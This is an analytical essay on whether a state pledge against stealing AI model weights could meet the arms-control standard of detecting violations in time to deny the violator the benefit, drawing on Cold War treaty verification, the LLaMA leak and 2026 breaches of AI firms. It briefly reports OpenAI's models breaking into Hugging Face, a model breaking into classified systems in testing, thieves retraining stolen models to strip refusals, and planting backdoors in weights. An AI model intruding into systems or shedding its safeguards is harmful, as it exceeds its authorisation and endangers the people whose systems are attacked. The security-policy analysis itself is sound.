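# Stolen AI model weights and the arms-control standard of timely detection

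## What "in time" means in arms control, and what a stolen model is

Arms-control verification is how states check that other states are keeping their weapons treaties. For decades, American officials have judged it largely by whether it detects violations early enough for them to respond and deny the violator the benefit. AI model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

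A promise between states not to steal each other's AI models may fail the arms-control test however quickly the victim finds out about a theft. A government that discovers a secret missile can demand its destruction and send people to watch, but nobody can confirm that a stolen model has been destroyed, because nobody can be sure how many copies exist. Some will conclude that detection always comes too late. Others will say that a victim who moves fast can still spoil the thief's gain, or that punishment is good enough if it prevents the next theft. No published work seems to address this exact question. These arguments come from writing on arms control, AI security or cyber-espionage. The arms-control writers had missiles and nuclear tests in mind, and applying any of these arguments to stolen weights is an inference.

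### Monitoring, verification and the compliance judgement

Monitoring means collecting facts that bear on an agreement. In the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, those facts came from satellites, radars that tracked missile tests, notices the two sides sent each other, and inspectors on the ground. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to eighteen inspections a year. By 2014, the two sides had exchanged more than 3,000 notices, according to *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* by the former US negotiator Edward Ifft (2014).

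Verification is a judgement political leaders make about what the facts mean. Ifft separates the facts from that judgement, as does the Arms Control Association in *Witness for the Prosecution*. Ifft divides the task into three questions: whether a state can detect illegal activity, who decides that the activity is illegal, and what the response should be. Only the first is mainly technical. He also thinks that verification will never be perfect, and that nobody should expect a certificate that no hidden warhead exists anywhere.

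A compliance judgement, which is a finding on whether a particular act broke a particular promise, can be slow and can be wrong. The physicist David Hafemeister describes one in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. In 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, six US agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site and a proper allowance for its geology. Hafemeister had taken a side in the dispute, but the reversal is documented. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found more generally that success in settling such disputes often depended on politics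 rather than technique. Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

Verification experts of the 1970s preferred the word "adequacy" to "verifiability", which sounded absolute, according to a Congressional Research Service footnote (1982). They graded adequacy by levels of confidence from high to very low. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty counted as adequately verifiable if US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or that affected the strategic balance, "in time for the United States to respond effectively".

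Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, explained to the Senate why he thought this standard was enough for SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range weapons. He argued that any Soviet cheating large enough to matter militarily would be detected early, and that cheating small enough to stay hidden would hardly be worth the political risk.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification and presented the change as a tightening. Eugene Rostow, its first arms-control director, wanted provisions that would give timely warning of real threats and prevent ambiguous situations. Critics of the older treaties thought the tightening overdue. The Heritage Foundation argued in *The Verification Issue* that verification had failed to deter Soviet violations, that these had often been militarily significant, and that the missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk was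 one of the worst. Hafemeister agrees that the radar clearly breached the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but denies that it would have helped to shoot down American missiles.

Paul Nitze gave the standard definition of "effective" verification at the Senate's 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty, which obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Nitze, who had opened the treaty negotiations for the United States, said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant move beyond the limits soon enough "to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister quotes the passage from a later Senate report. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition for the next nuclear treaty, START I, and added that a verification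 regime should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

Nitze's wording adds very little to the "adequate" standard. Both depend on whether a violation is militarily significant and whether a response can come in time. Nitze's wording does specify that an effective response must deny the violator the benefit of the violation, and this requirement matters most for stolen software.

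In a December 1987 speech, preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles from INF inspectors. Only inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal, offered hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have such rights in America. But he argued that a hidden missile is a poor weapon, because the Soviets could not test it, train troops on it or maintain its bases without being seen. The following month he told senators that a secret force would steadily become less reliable, as Belcher (1988) reported for the *Washington Times* in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. Senator Jesse Helms was not persuaded, and cited classified estimates that the Soviets might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 they had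 declared. William Colby, a former CIA director, sided with Nitze at the hearings. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), he conceded that the Soviets could hide a few weapons but not "an effective military force".

### Krass's case for the standard

Allan Krass, an American physicist, had already defended this way of judging treaties in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the chapter *The politics of verification*, he sorts the American debate into three camps, using another analyst's labels. The "substantive" camp cares about violations that change the military balance. "Legalists" treat a treaty as a contract and count every breach, because they see small breaches as signs of bad faith or tests of the other side's resolve. The "metaphysical" camp presumes cheating and wants proof that none has occurred.

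Krass rejects the metaphysical position on logical grounds, because evidence can prove a violation but can't prove that there are none. He objects to the legalists on practical grounds. To catch every small breach, a government has to make its sensors and analysts more sensitive, which produces more false alarms, ambiguous incidents and public accusations, and these eventually cause the treaty to collapse. In the book's final chapter, he concludes that a verification system can stay workable only if its standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to make an appropriate response. He dismisses the switch from "adequate" to "effective" as "little more than a semantic and symbolic device", and Nitze's definition three years later largely supports him.

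The standard's weak point is the word "significant", as Krass recognizes. He discusses a proposal to ban the production of nuclear explosive material, under which verification would be good enough if it could catch secret production of more than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That rate, only one percent a year, was enough for at least 1,000 warheads annually, and Brown warned that any president who called that adequate would probably read about it on the front page of the *New York Times*. People who think small advantages in weapons bring political power will set the threshold low, while those who think a secure ability to retaliate is enough will set it high. Krass replies that this dispute belongs in a debate about military doctrine. That is reasonable, but the standard can't be applied until somebody has decided how much cheating matters.

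### Three intervals

The words "in time" cover three separate lengths of time:

- D, the detection delay, runs from the start of a violation until the victim knows of it.
- R, the response time, runs from that moment until a countermeasure takes effect.
- B, the time to benefit, runs from the start of the violation until the violator begins to gain from it.

A response denies the violator its benefit if it takes effect before the benefit begins, so the standard comes down to

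D + R < B.

The letters are shorthand for this discussion and don't come from any treaty or official text. The idea behind them is fairly common, though, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reasons similarly when it sets timeliness goals for its nuclear inspections.

Rearranged, the condition reads D < B − R, which sets an upper limit on the detection delay. A government that can respond quickly can tolerate slower detection. If R alone is longer than B, the victim fails the test even if it detects the violation the instant it starts, so better sensors do not help.

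R includes more than building a countermeasure, because governments have to convince themselves, and usually their allies, before they act. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a Soviet type that the INF Treaty covered, and Washington learned for the first time that three Eastern European countries had them. Hafemeister puts the number at 72. The president's compliance report first addressed the matter in February 1991, and a supplementary report in September 1991 found that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the rules for destroying such missiles. That hedged finding came a year and a half after Washington learned of the missiles. The delay did little harm, because nobody thought 72 short-range missiles in the hands of crumbling allies would change the balance.

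A missile silo stands on a particular country's territory, so anyone who detects a violation there usually knows who committed it. The victim of a computer intrusion may know that someone got in but not who. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an intrusion with enough confidence to act on it, then takes additional time, and that time should be counted in R.

### A worked example with missiles

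Suppose a treaty holds two rival states to 1,000 missiles each, one of them secretly adds 100 a year, and the balance shifts once it is 300 missiles ahead. The cheater needs three years to build that lead, so B is 36 months.

Satellites detect the new silos after eight months, so D is 8. The victim spends four months checking the evidence and confronting the other side, then another 14 months deploying missiles of its own, so R is 18. The response is in place after 26 months, ten months before the balance would have shifted. By then the cheater has about 217 extra missiles but no advantage from them. The victim could still have responded in time with a detection delay of up to 36 − 18 = 18 months. If detection had taken 20 months, the response would have been two months late.

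These numbers are invented, but real estimates took the same form. In *SALT II* (Mershon Center, 1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman estimated that a major new weapon took at least ten years to get from research to deployment. They judged that the United States would probably miss the research stage but had a fair to excellent chance of noticing each of the others, which were development, testing, production and deployment. Even if each of those four chances were only one in two, which they considered too pessimistic, the Soviets would get through all four stages unseen about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625).

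That calculation is optimistic. It treats the stages as independent, although a state that has found a way to hide its tests may be good at hiding its factories too. It also counts a discovery at any stage as a success. If the victim needs so long to respond that a discovery during deployment comes too late, only the first three stages count, and the chance of finding out in time falls from about 94 percent to 87.5 percent. Milburn and Watman would answer that deployment itself is slow, with a long gap between the first launchers and a working force. Their optimism depends on that slowness, since B is measured in years and the work is visible for most of that time.

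### What a thief gets

The AI models that answer questions or write software are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust each number to improve the output. The final numbers are the weights, and they contain most of what the developer paid for. The program that runs the network is short by comparison, and good engineers can write another.

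Developers spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on computing to train a leading model, and more on salaries, data and failed experiments. Copying the result costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, and a disk that size costs about $100, a millionth of a $100 million training bill. A thief still needs specialised chips to run the model and people who know how to set it up, but does not have to train it.

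Exfiltration, or copying data out of its owner's systems without permission, leaves the original in place. An inspector who counts missiles at a base can notice that one is missing, but an AI company whose weights have been stolen still has them, and the model works exactly as before. The only trace of the theft is in the records of who opened the file and what went out over the network.

Distillation reproduces some of a rival model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, but it still has to supply a base model, computing power and engineering. Because the questions go through the owner's service, the owner can see them and close suspicious accounts while the copying is still going on. By contrast, a thief who has the weights has the complete model, including abilities that the owner's safeguards normally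 keep from customers. The thief can also train the model further to remove its refusals, and nobody can cut off the thief's access.

Distillation resembles the secret missile programme in that the benefit grows gradually, and a victim who notices halfway can stop the rest. Weight theft cannot be stopped partway once the complete file is out, which undermines the reasoning behind the "adequate" and "effective" standards. Brown's double bind assumed that cheating small enough to hide would be too small to matter, and Colby assumed the same when he dismissed a few hidden missiles. With weights, one successful copy is the entire violation, and the thief can run as many copies as its chips allow. Nitze's point about reliability does not carry over either. A missile that nobody can test-fire becomes less dependable as it ages, but a thief can keep testing a stolen model inside its own data centre.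 The model will fall behind newer ones, but it will not stop working.

### The pledge and the public record

A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal AI technology from another country's companies or knowingly support its theft. The closest precedent is the 2015 pledge between the United States and China on commercial cyber-espionage, and no government appears to have announced one specific to AI. The pledge covers training methods and source code as well as weights. It binds states, so a criminal gang that steals a model on its own account breaks the law but does not put its government in breach. Whether distillation counts as theft would depend on the agreed text.

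American practice allows arms-control agreements that cannot be effectively verified. The U.S. Code's section on *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress how far the United States can verify the arms-control agreements it concludes. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised that if effective verification is not possible, the administration should say so, and that it can still pursue the agreement if it judges that to be in the national interest.

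The International AI Safety Report 2026 identified no confirmed case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but weights have been leaked. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone with access put it on a public file-sharing network, and soon nobody could recall the copies.

It is hard to know how reassuring the lack of confirmed thefts is, because a theft might go unnoticed, and a company or intelligence agency that noticed one might keep quiet. It would also be a mistake to treat the lack of confirmed thefts as evidence of hidden ones. Krass discussed this error in a maxim popular with Cold War hawks: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." He pointed out that this is true by definition and so is evidence of nothing. There is also no confirmed case from which to measure D.

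## The view that theft is always detected too late

On the most pessimistic view, no detection delay D is short enough, so nobody needs to measure it. If a victim can never recover a stolen model, a government that learns of the theft after an hour is no better off than one that learns after a year.

On this view, the owner still has the original weights after a theft, so it has to learn of the theft from its own network records or from intelligence about the thief. Either way, it will probably find out after the copy has left.

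By the time a theft is detected, there may be several copies of the weights. The thief can put one on a disk in a safe and send others to a military laboratory and a friendly company. Stolen access keys, which let software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, are different because their owner can cancel them, while the owner of stolen weights cannot disable the copies. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a case that the security firm Wiz traced that autumn. The thieves tested a key within 30 minutes of getting it, checked over several days that it still worked, and on the fourth day began sending about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The company then fixed the problem. If it had cancelled the key on the third day, the thieves would have gained almost nothing.

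Inspection does not help much either. Inspectors who watched a thief delete a model would know only that one disk was empty. To check for other copies, they would have to search every storage device in the country and compare the files with the model's weights, or a digital fingerprint computed from them, supplied by the owner. If the thief had trained the model a little further, the fingerprint would no longer match.

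The usual response to missile cheating is to build more weapons, which restores the balance even though the cheater keeps what it built. That doesn't work for weight theft, because the victim has lost its lead, not the model, and another copy adds nothing. If its best model was eight months ahead of the rival's, the theft cuts that lead to zero, and the victim can regain it only by advancing faster than before, when it was presumably already going as fast as it could. The lead may return if the thief can't improve on what it took, but that would happen whether or not anyone detected the theft.

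The pessimist counts only recovery of the weights as a response in the condition D + R < B. Recovery never happens, so R is infinite and the condition fails for every value of D.

### What Meta could not take back

The LLaMA leak illustrates this view well because detection took almost no time. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the model, in four sizes, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with one another. It has no central server to shut down, and the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents soon carried the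 model. Somebody also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add a torrent link.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it stood by its way of sharing models with researchers. It also began sending copyright notices to websites. Users had already put the model on the software host GitHub and the AI model host Hugging Face. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total.

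That was a large takedown for a single letter, but it worked only because GitHub is subject to American copyright law. The notice did not remove the files on people's own disks or stop the torrents that shared them. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask what it had done to limit the damage, and argued that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (Hawley, 2023).

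The Meta case is a weak test of what a determined victim could do. The senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, so Meta had limited reason to fight hard. Unlike the users of 4chan, a state thief would keep the model secret, and one government might control every copy. That government could delete them all, but the victim would find it hard to believe that it had. Still, in both cases the owner depends on the cooperation of whoever has the file. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that open-weight models, which developers publish deliberately, come with "no undo button", and the same is true of leaked or stolen models.

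### Information without warning

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes the timing problem in arms-control terms in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an August article for the website War on the Rocks. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. If monitors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, the regime "provides information, not a warning".

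Daley writes about declared training runs and does not discuss theft, so applying his sentence to stolen weights is an inference. If anything, theft is harder to detect in time. He thinks monitors have a reasonable chance of detecting large training runs, because such runs need many chips, a lot of power and much coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. When weights are stolen, the model is already finished before the violation starts.

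He is not a pessimist, though, and wants monitoring to continue throughout training, with quick challenges to suspicious activity and graduated penalties such as extra inspections or suspended market access. The equivalent for theft would be monitoring while the weights are being copied, for example with limits on outbound data. This would happen in the victim's own network, so the victim would not need the rival's permission.

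Daley's main claim does support the pessimists on deletion. He argues that verification problems make one another worse: monitoring that gives more assurance also exposes more secrets, so the inspected state restricts access, and the remaining doubt gives domestic opponents a reason to demand still more. A search for stolen weights would probably set off this cycle quickly. Inspectors who monitor training can start from the number of chips and the electricity a data centre uses, but to find a file they would have to search the storage of laboratories and ministries, which no government is likely to allow.

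Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, has publicly raised the same fear. In a letter on 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, he warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with a single click by stealing the weights of an advanced model, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that Khanna asked the companies for data on every known illegal attempt to access their weights and for details of their defences.

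Khanna's "single click" claim assumes that a country with the file has caught up. He may be right, but the parts of the letters that Reuters quoted don't estimate what China would still need to use a stolen model. They do suggest that a senior member of the relevant committee did not know how often anyone had tried to steal one.

### The sceptics of AI agreements

Two American think tanks oppose AI agreements with China on historical grounds. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking but signing nothing, citing two earlier treaties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, leaving the others with navies planned around limits that Japan no longer observed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, stayed in it and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes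 in history. R Street thinks AI agreements would be prone to both kinds of failure, because a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

R Street is discussing limits on AI development, and the naval example does not carry over well to theft. A navy that obeys a tonnage limit gives up ships, while a state that keeps a promise not to steal models gives up only what it would have stolen and can still build as many of its own as it likes. The biological example is closer because nobody saw the cheating. A no-theft pledge could do real damage if companies or governments relied on it and spent less on security.

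Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules, and because slowing everyone down helps whoever is behind. They consider verification hopeless because, they say, the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. According to a note in the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing that example.

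The example does not matter much for theft. Inspectors of a no-theft pledge would not need to know what the thief uses the model for, because having it is already a breach. The authors also say that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. This objection is stronger for theft, because an inspector looking for stolen weights would need secrets from both the owner and the suspect.

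If theft is always detected too late, verification is useful only for dealing with the aftermath. A government could use the findings to retaliate, demand compensation, or help companies protect their next models. Retaliation could include sanctions like those proposed for distillation in an April 2026 House bill, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

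### Compensation

In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what a state owes after breaking international law. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. The offending state must stop the violation and make full reparation. It must first restore the situation that existed before the violation (restitution), unless that is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. It must then compensate for any remaining damage that can be valued in money, including lost profits that the victim can establish.

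Stolen weights fit these rules awkwardly. Returning the file would be pointless, because the owner still has it. Restitution would instead mean deleting every copy and any model the thief had built from one. A government that controls all the copies could do that, so restitution is arguably not impossible in the legal sense, though nobody could confirm it. A tribunal might therefore order deletion and also award money, reasoning that a deletion nobody can check does not repair the damage.

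A victim with only a political pledge may be unable to show that the theft was wrongful under the articles, which require a breach of an obligation under international law. A political pledge, like the 2015 one between Presidents Obama and Xi, does not create such an obligation, so the victim would need to rely on another rule. International law does not clearly prohibit espionage, and governments disagree about whether breaking into a foreign network violates the other country's sovereignty. France has said that it can, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations.

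A binding treaty would solve that problem but would still need a court. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so they would have to agree on a tribunal beforehand. Hostile governments have agreed on one before. The 1981 accords that ended the Tehran hostage crisis created a tribunal for claims between Iran and the United States, and put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account to pay successful American claimants. A no-theft treaty could require similar deposits from both sides.

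The tribunal would then have to price the model. Suppose a developer has spent $500 million on one, including research and failed experiments, and a foreign government steals it and gives it to its own companies. The developer does not sell in that country, but it loses customers elsewhere, which costs it $50 million in profit. The thief has saved most of the $500 million it would have needed to build something similar.

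A tribunal could also ask what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller for a licence, but a sale might not have been legal. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, in an order too vague to show whether it covered the models themselves or only their use.

The 2001 articles base compensation on the victim's damage and do not provide for punitive damages. In this invented example, the thief would owe $50 million for something that saved it close to $500 million, and it would still have the model. Nitze's definition requires denying the violator its benefit, and this compensation would fall far short of that. Khanna's main worry, the loss of a national lead, has no market price, and a tribunal would probably reject a claim for it as too speculative.

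A treaty could set a fixed penalty larger than any plausible saving. Both governments would have to accept that sum before either knew which of them would pay it.

### What a theft teaches the victim

Security is the more promising use of verification, because the victim can improve it without the thief's help. Companies already hire people to try to break into their systems, but these testers usually work for a few weeks on agreed targets, and they generally leave suppliers alone because the suppliers have not consented. A real intruder ignores these limits, and afterwards the victim can study which route a motivated attacker chose, how long the break-in went unnoticed, and what the attacker wanted.

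Fireworks AI, which runs and customises AI models for more than 10,000 companies, discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody had used internal credentials to reach customers' secret keys. In its first notice, the company reported no evidence of access to models or training data, according to Infobae. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they used the provider the next day to get into those machines and run their own program.

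On 9 November, with help from investigators at Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks published a longer list of what the intruders had accessed. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the list included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, linked the unfinished models to the earlier breach. If so, the company's first notice missed them, and 34 days passed between the discovery of that intrusion and the public disclosure that it had exposed weights. If the intruders reached the weights only on 24 October, the gap was 16 days. Either way, detecting an intrusion does not by itself reveal what was taken.

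A no-theft pledge concerns a different kind of theft, since these attackers belonged to a criminal group that wanted access keys to resell, and the weights were unfinished. But Fireworks learned things from the breach that a test of only its own systems would have missed, above all that attackers could get in through an outside supplier. The company replaced compromised credentials, removed unnecessary permissions, closed network routes, improved its logs and moved some training work to an isolated environment. For some services, it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves.

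Such lessons can also be narrow. Whatever Fireworks fixed after 6 October did not protect it on 24 October, when the intruders came through the supplier. A victim learns about the route one thief used, but a state's hackers may have several others ready.

Other companies can learn from a theft if the victim tells them about it. Infobae reported that at least 14 AI platforms had disclosed incidents in October and early November. Wiz found that the same version of one program had examined keys stolen from two companies. A company that knows about the program can search its own records for it. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by April. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended more sharing of threat information and stronger defences.

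Companies may prefer to keep quiet about a theft, though. In April, Senator Banks's office published letters asking nine AI companies whether they had a policy of notifying the government of security threats they detected. A no-theft agreement would give the government a stronger reason to insist on an answer.

A documented theft may also persuade companies to pay for protection they have put off. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level three on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that this is probably enough to deter criminals but may not stop government hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed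 hackers*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access. These steps could slow the development of new models, so a company in a race has a reason to postpone them. It can also dismiss a consultant's warning more easily than a real theft.

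Most of these benefits come from detection and would exist without any pledge. A company can learn as much from a criminal's intrusion as from a state's. A verified pledge might add evidence from outside the victim's network, such as an intelligence agency's knowledge of who was responsible and what tools they used, if the agency is willing to share it.

### Recovering the copy and denying the benefit

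Pessimists are right that the victim cannot get a stolen model back. But Nitze's definition requires only a response that denies the violator the benefit, and in the missile example the victim does this even though the cheater keeps its extra missiles. To conclude that no response to weight theft can do the same, pessimists must also assume that the thief benefits as soon as it has the file.

This view is nearly true for some uses of a stolen model. Dodge and Hochberg recount that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, in every major operating system and web browser, before its release. A thief could start looking for flaws as soon as it had such a model running. It might profit from them within a few weeks, without needing many users or a large business.

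Other uses take longer, because offering the model to millions of people or using it heavily in research requires many chips, the electricity to run them and engineers who can keep the system working. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on this. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and say that America's hold on these supplies could last up to ten years with proper controls. Denying chips would do nothing about a stolen model if having the weights were enough. They also concede that enforcement is poor. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Whether a shortage of chips would hold back a thief is therefore a question of fact that cannot be settled by pointing out that the copy is permanent.

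In their historical example, the other parties to the Versailles Treaty knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. Detection came early enough, and the failure was in R. A pessimist could fairly expect governments to be just as slow after a weight theft, but that prediction has little to do with whether anyone can recall the stolen file.

The pessimist and the optimist disagree mainly about when the thief begins to benefit. If the benefit begins when the file arrives, the victim can meet the standard only by stopping the theft in progress. If it begins when the thief has the model running on enough chips to matter, the victim still has some time to act after the weights are stolen.

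## The view that a detected theft can still be answered in time

Optimists count a response as timely if it denies the thief the benefit of the theft, so the victim has until the end of B to act. The victim may also be able to lengthen B. Washington had few ways to slow a Soviet missile factory, but a government that controls the supply of chips can delay the benefit a thief gets from a stolen model.

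B differs from one use to another, so a response that takes effect after three months may be too late to stop a search for software flaws but early enough to hinder a service for millions of people.

### From break-in to advantage

A theft passes through five stages: access, copying, setting the model up, using it, and gaining an advantage.

During access, the intruder is inside the network but has not yet taken the weights, so the victim can still prevent any loss. After OpenAI's own AI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, patched the flaws and reported the incident to law enforcement, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. These steps would have been the same for any intruder.

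The victim can still cut the connection while the thief is copying the weights. A thief who has only two-thirds of a model's layers cannot simply run them, and would have to retrain the missing part. Copying may take minutes or weeks, depending on the size of the file and how much data can leave the network unnoticed.

A leading AI laboratory could probably set up a stolen model in days or weeks, and a less experienced thief would need longer. The victim can't undo the theft, but it can make the thief wary of using the copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, which would expose anyone who ran a stolen copy to attack. The announcement could be a bluff, but the thief would still have to search perhaps a trillion weights for backdoors. The drawback is that the announcement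 could also make paying customers wary.

Once the thief is using the model, the victim can try to limit how many copies the thief runs and protect the likely targets. After the thief has gained an advantage, the victim can only offset it, mainly by building something better.

### The available responses

The times below are rough estimates of how long each response takes once the victim knows of the theft.

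| Response | Who must act | Time to take effect | Proof of who did it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the connection | The developer | Minutes to hours | Not needed |
| Warn allies | The government | Days | Not needed |
| Give defenders early use of the model | The developer | Days to start, months to repair what they find | Not needed |
| Prepare defences against its known abilities | Governments, software makers, hospitals, utilities | Weeks to years | Not needed |
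| Tighten access to chips and cloud computing | Governments, chipmakers, cloud companies | Weeks for a rule, months for a shortage | Needed to single out one country |
| Bring forward a successor | The developer | Months | Not needed |
| Sabotage the thief's project | Intelligence agencies or armed forces | Days with access already in place, otherwise months or more | Needed |

Cutting the connection is the only response that can keep the intruder from benefiting at all, and it works only while the file is still being transferred. After that, it protects whatever the intruder has not yet taken, such as the training code or the next model.

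Governments can write export rules quickly. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But Anthropic still controlled that model and could switch it off. After a theft, new rules mostly limit how many more chips the thief can add, because nobody can switch off those already in its data centre.

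InfoCom's *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026) reported that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, has named export restrictions and diplomatic protests as possible answers to distillation. Restrictions could work much faster if the chips enforced them. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose chips that need regular permission from their supplier to keep running, so the supplier could disable them much as an owner can disable a stolen phone. They think existing security features could support this through software updates, though they concede that the system would not be perfectly secure.

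Without such features, somebody has to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. A government that has just stolen a model is unlikely to do that, and Scher and Thiergart think most other methods of checking need years of research.

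A larger problem with relying on chips is that a thief has skipped the training run, the step that a chip shortage obstructs most. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping its rivals short of chips, calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing leading models and credits export controls with protecting the American lead, but a thief only has to run the model. If one copy of the stolen model occupies eight chips, a thief with 800 chips can run 100 copies day and night, which may be plenty for finding software flaws. A shortage would do much more to hinder a service for tens of millions of people.

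Unlike missile planners, the owner of a stolen model has an identical copy and can use it to find out exactly what the thief's version can do. It can also lend its copy to the people the thief might attack, for their defence.

One response to a theft is to let companies use the stolen model to find weaknesses in their own products, and Anthropic has already done this without a theft. In Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it gave companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco use of Mythos Preview for this purpose. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Tests of the model also suggest how quickly a thief might work. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said the model had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within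 hours. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying the model had found weaknesses in secure government systems.

A flaw can be found in hours, but Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the software running power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years, sometimes because its maker has gone out of business. If the thief and the defenders start looking on the same day, the thief has the advantage because it needs only one unrepaired flaw, so the defenders need a head start. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that early access helps only if the government also passes information on quickly enough for people to make repairs. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, tells federal agencies to harden their systems and creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to Spencer Fane's *When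 the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Repairs made under such programmes reduce the value of any later theft, however long it goes undetected.

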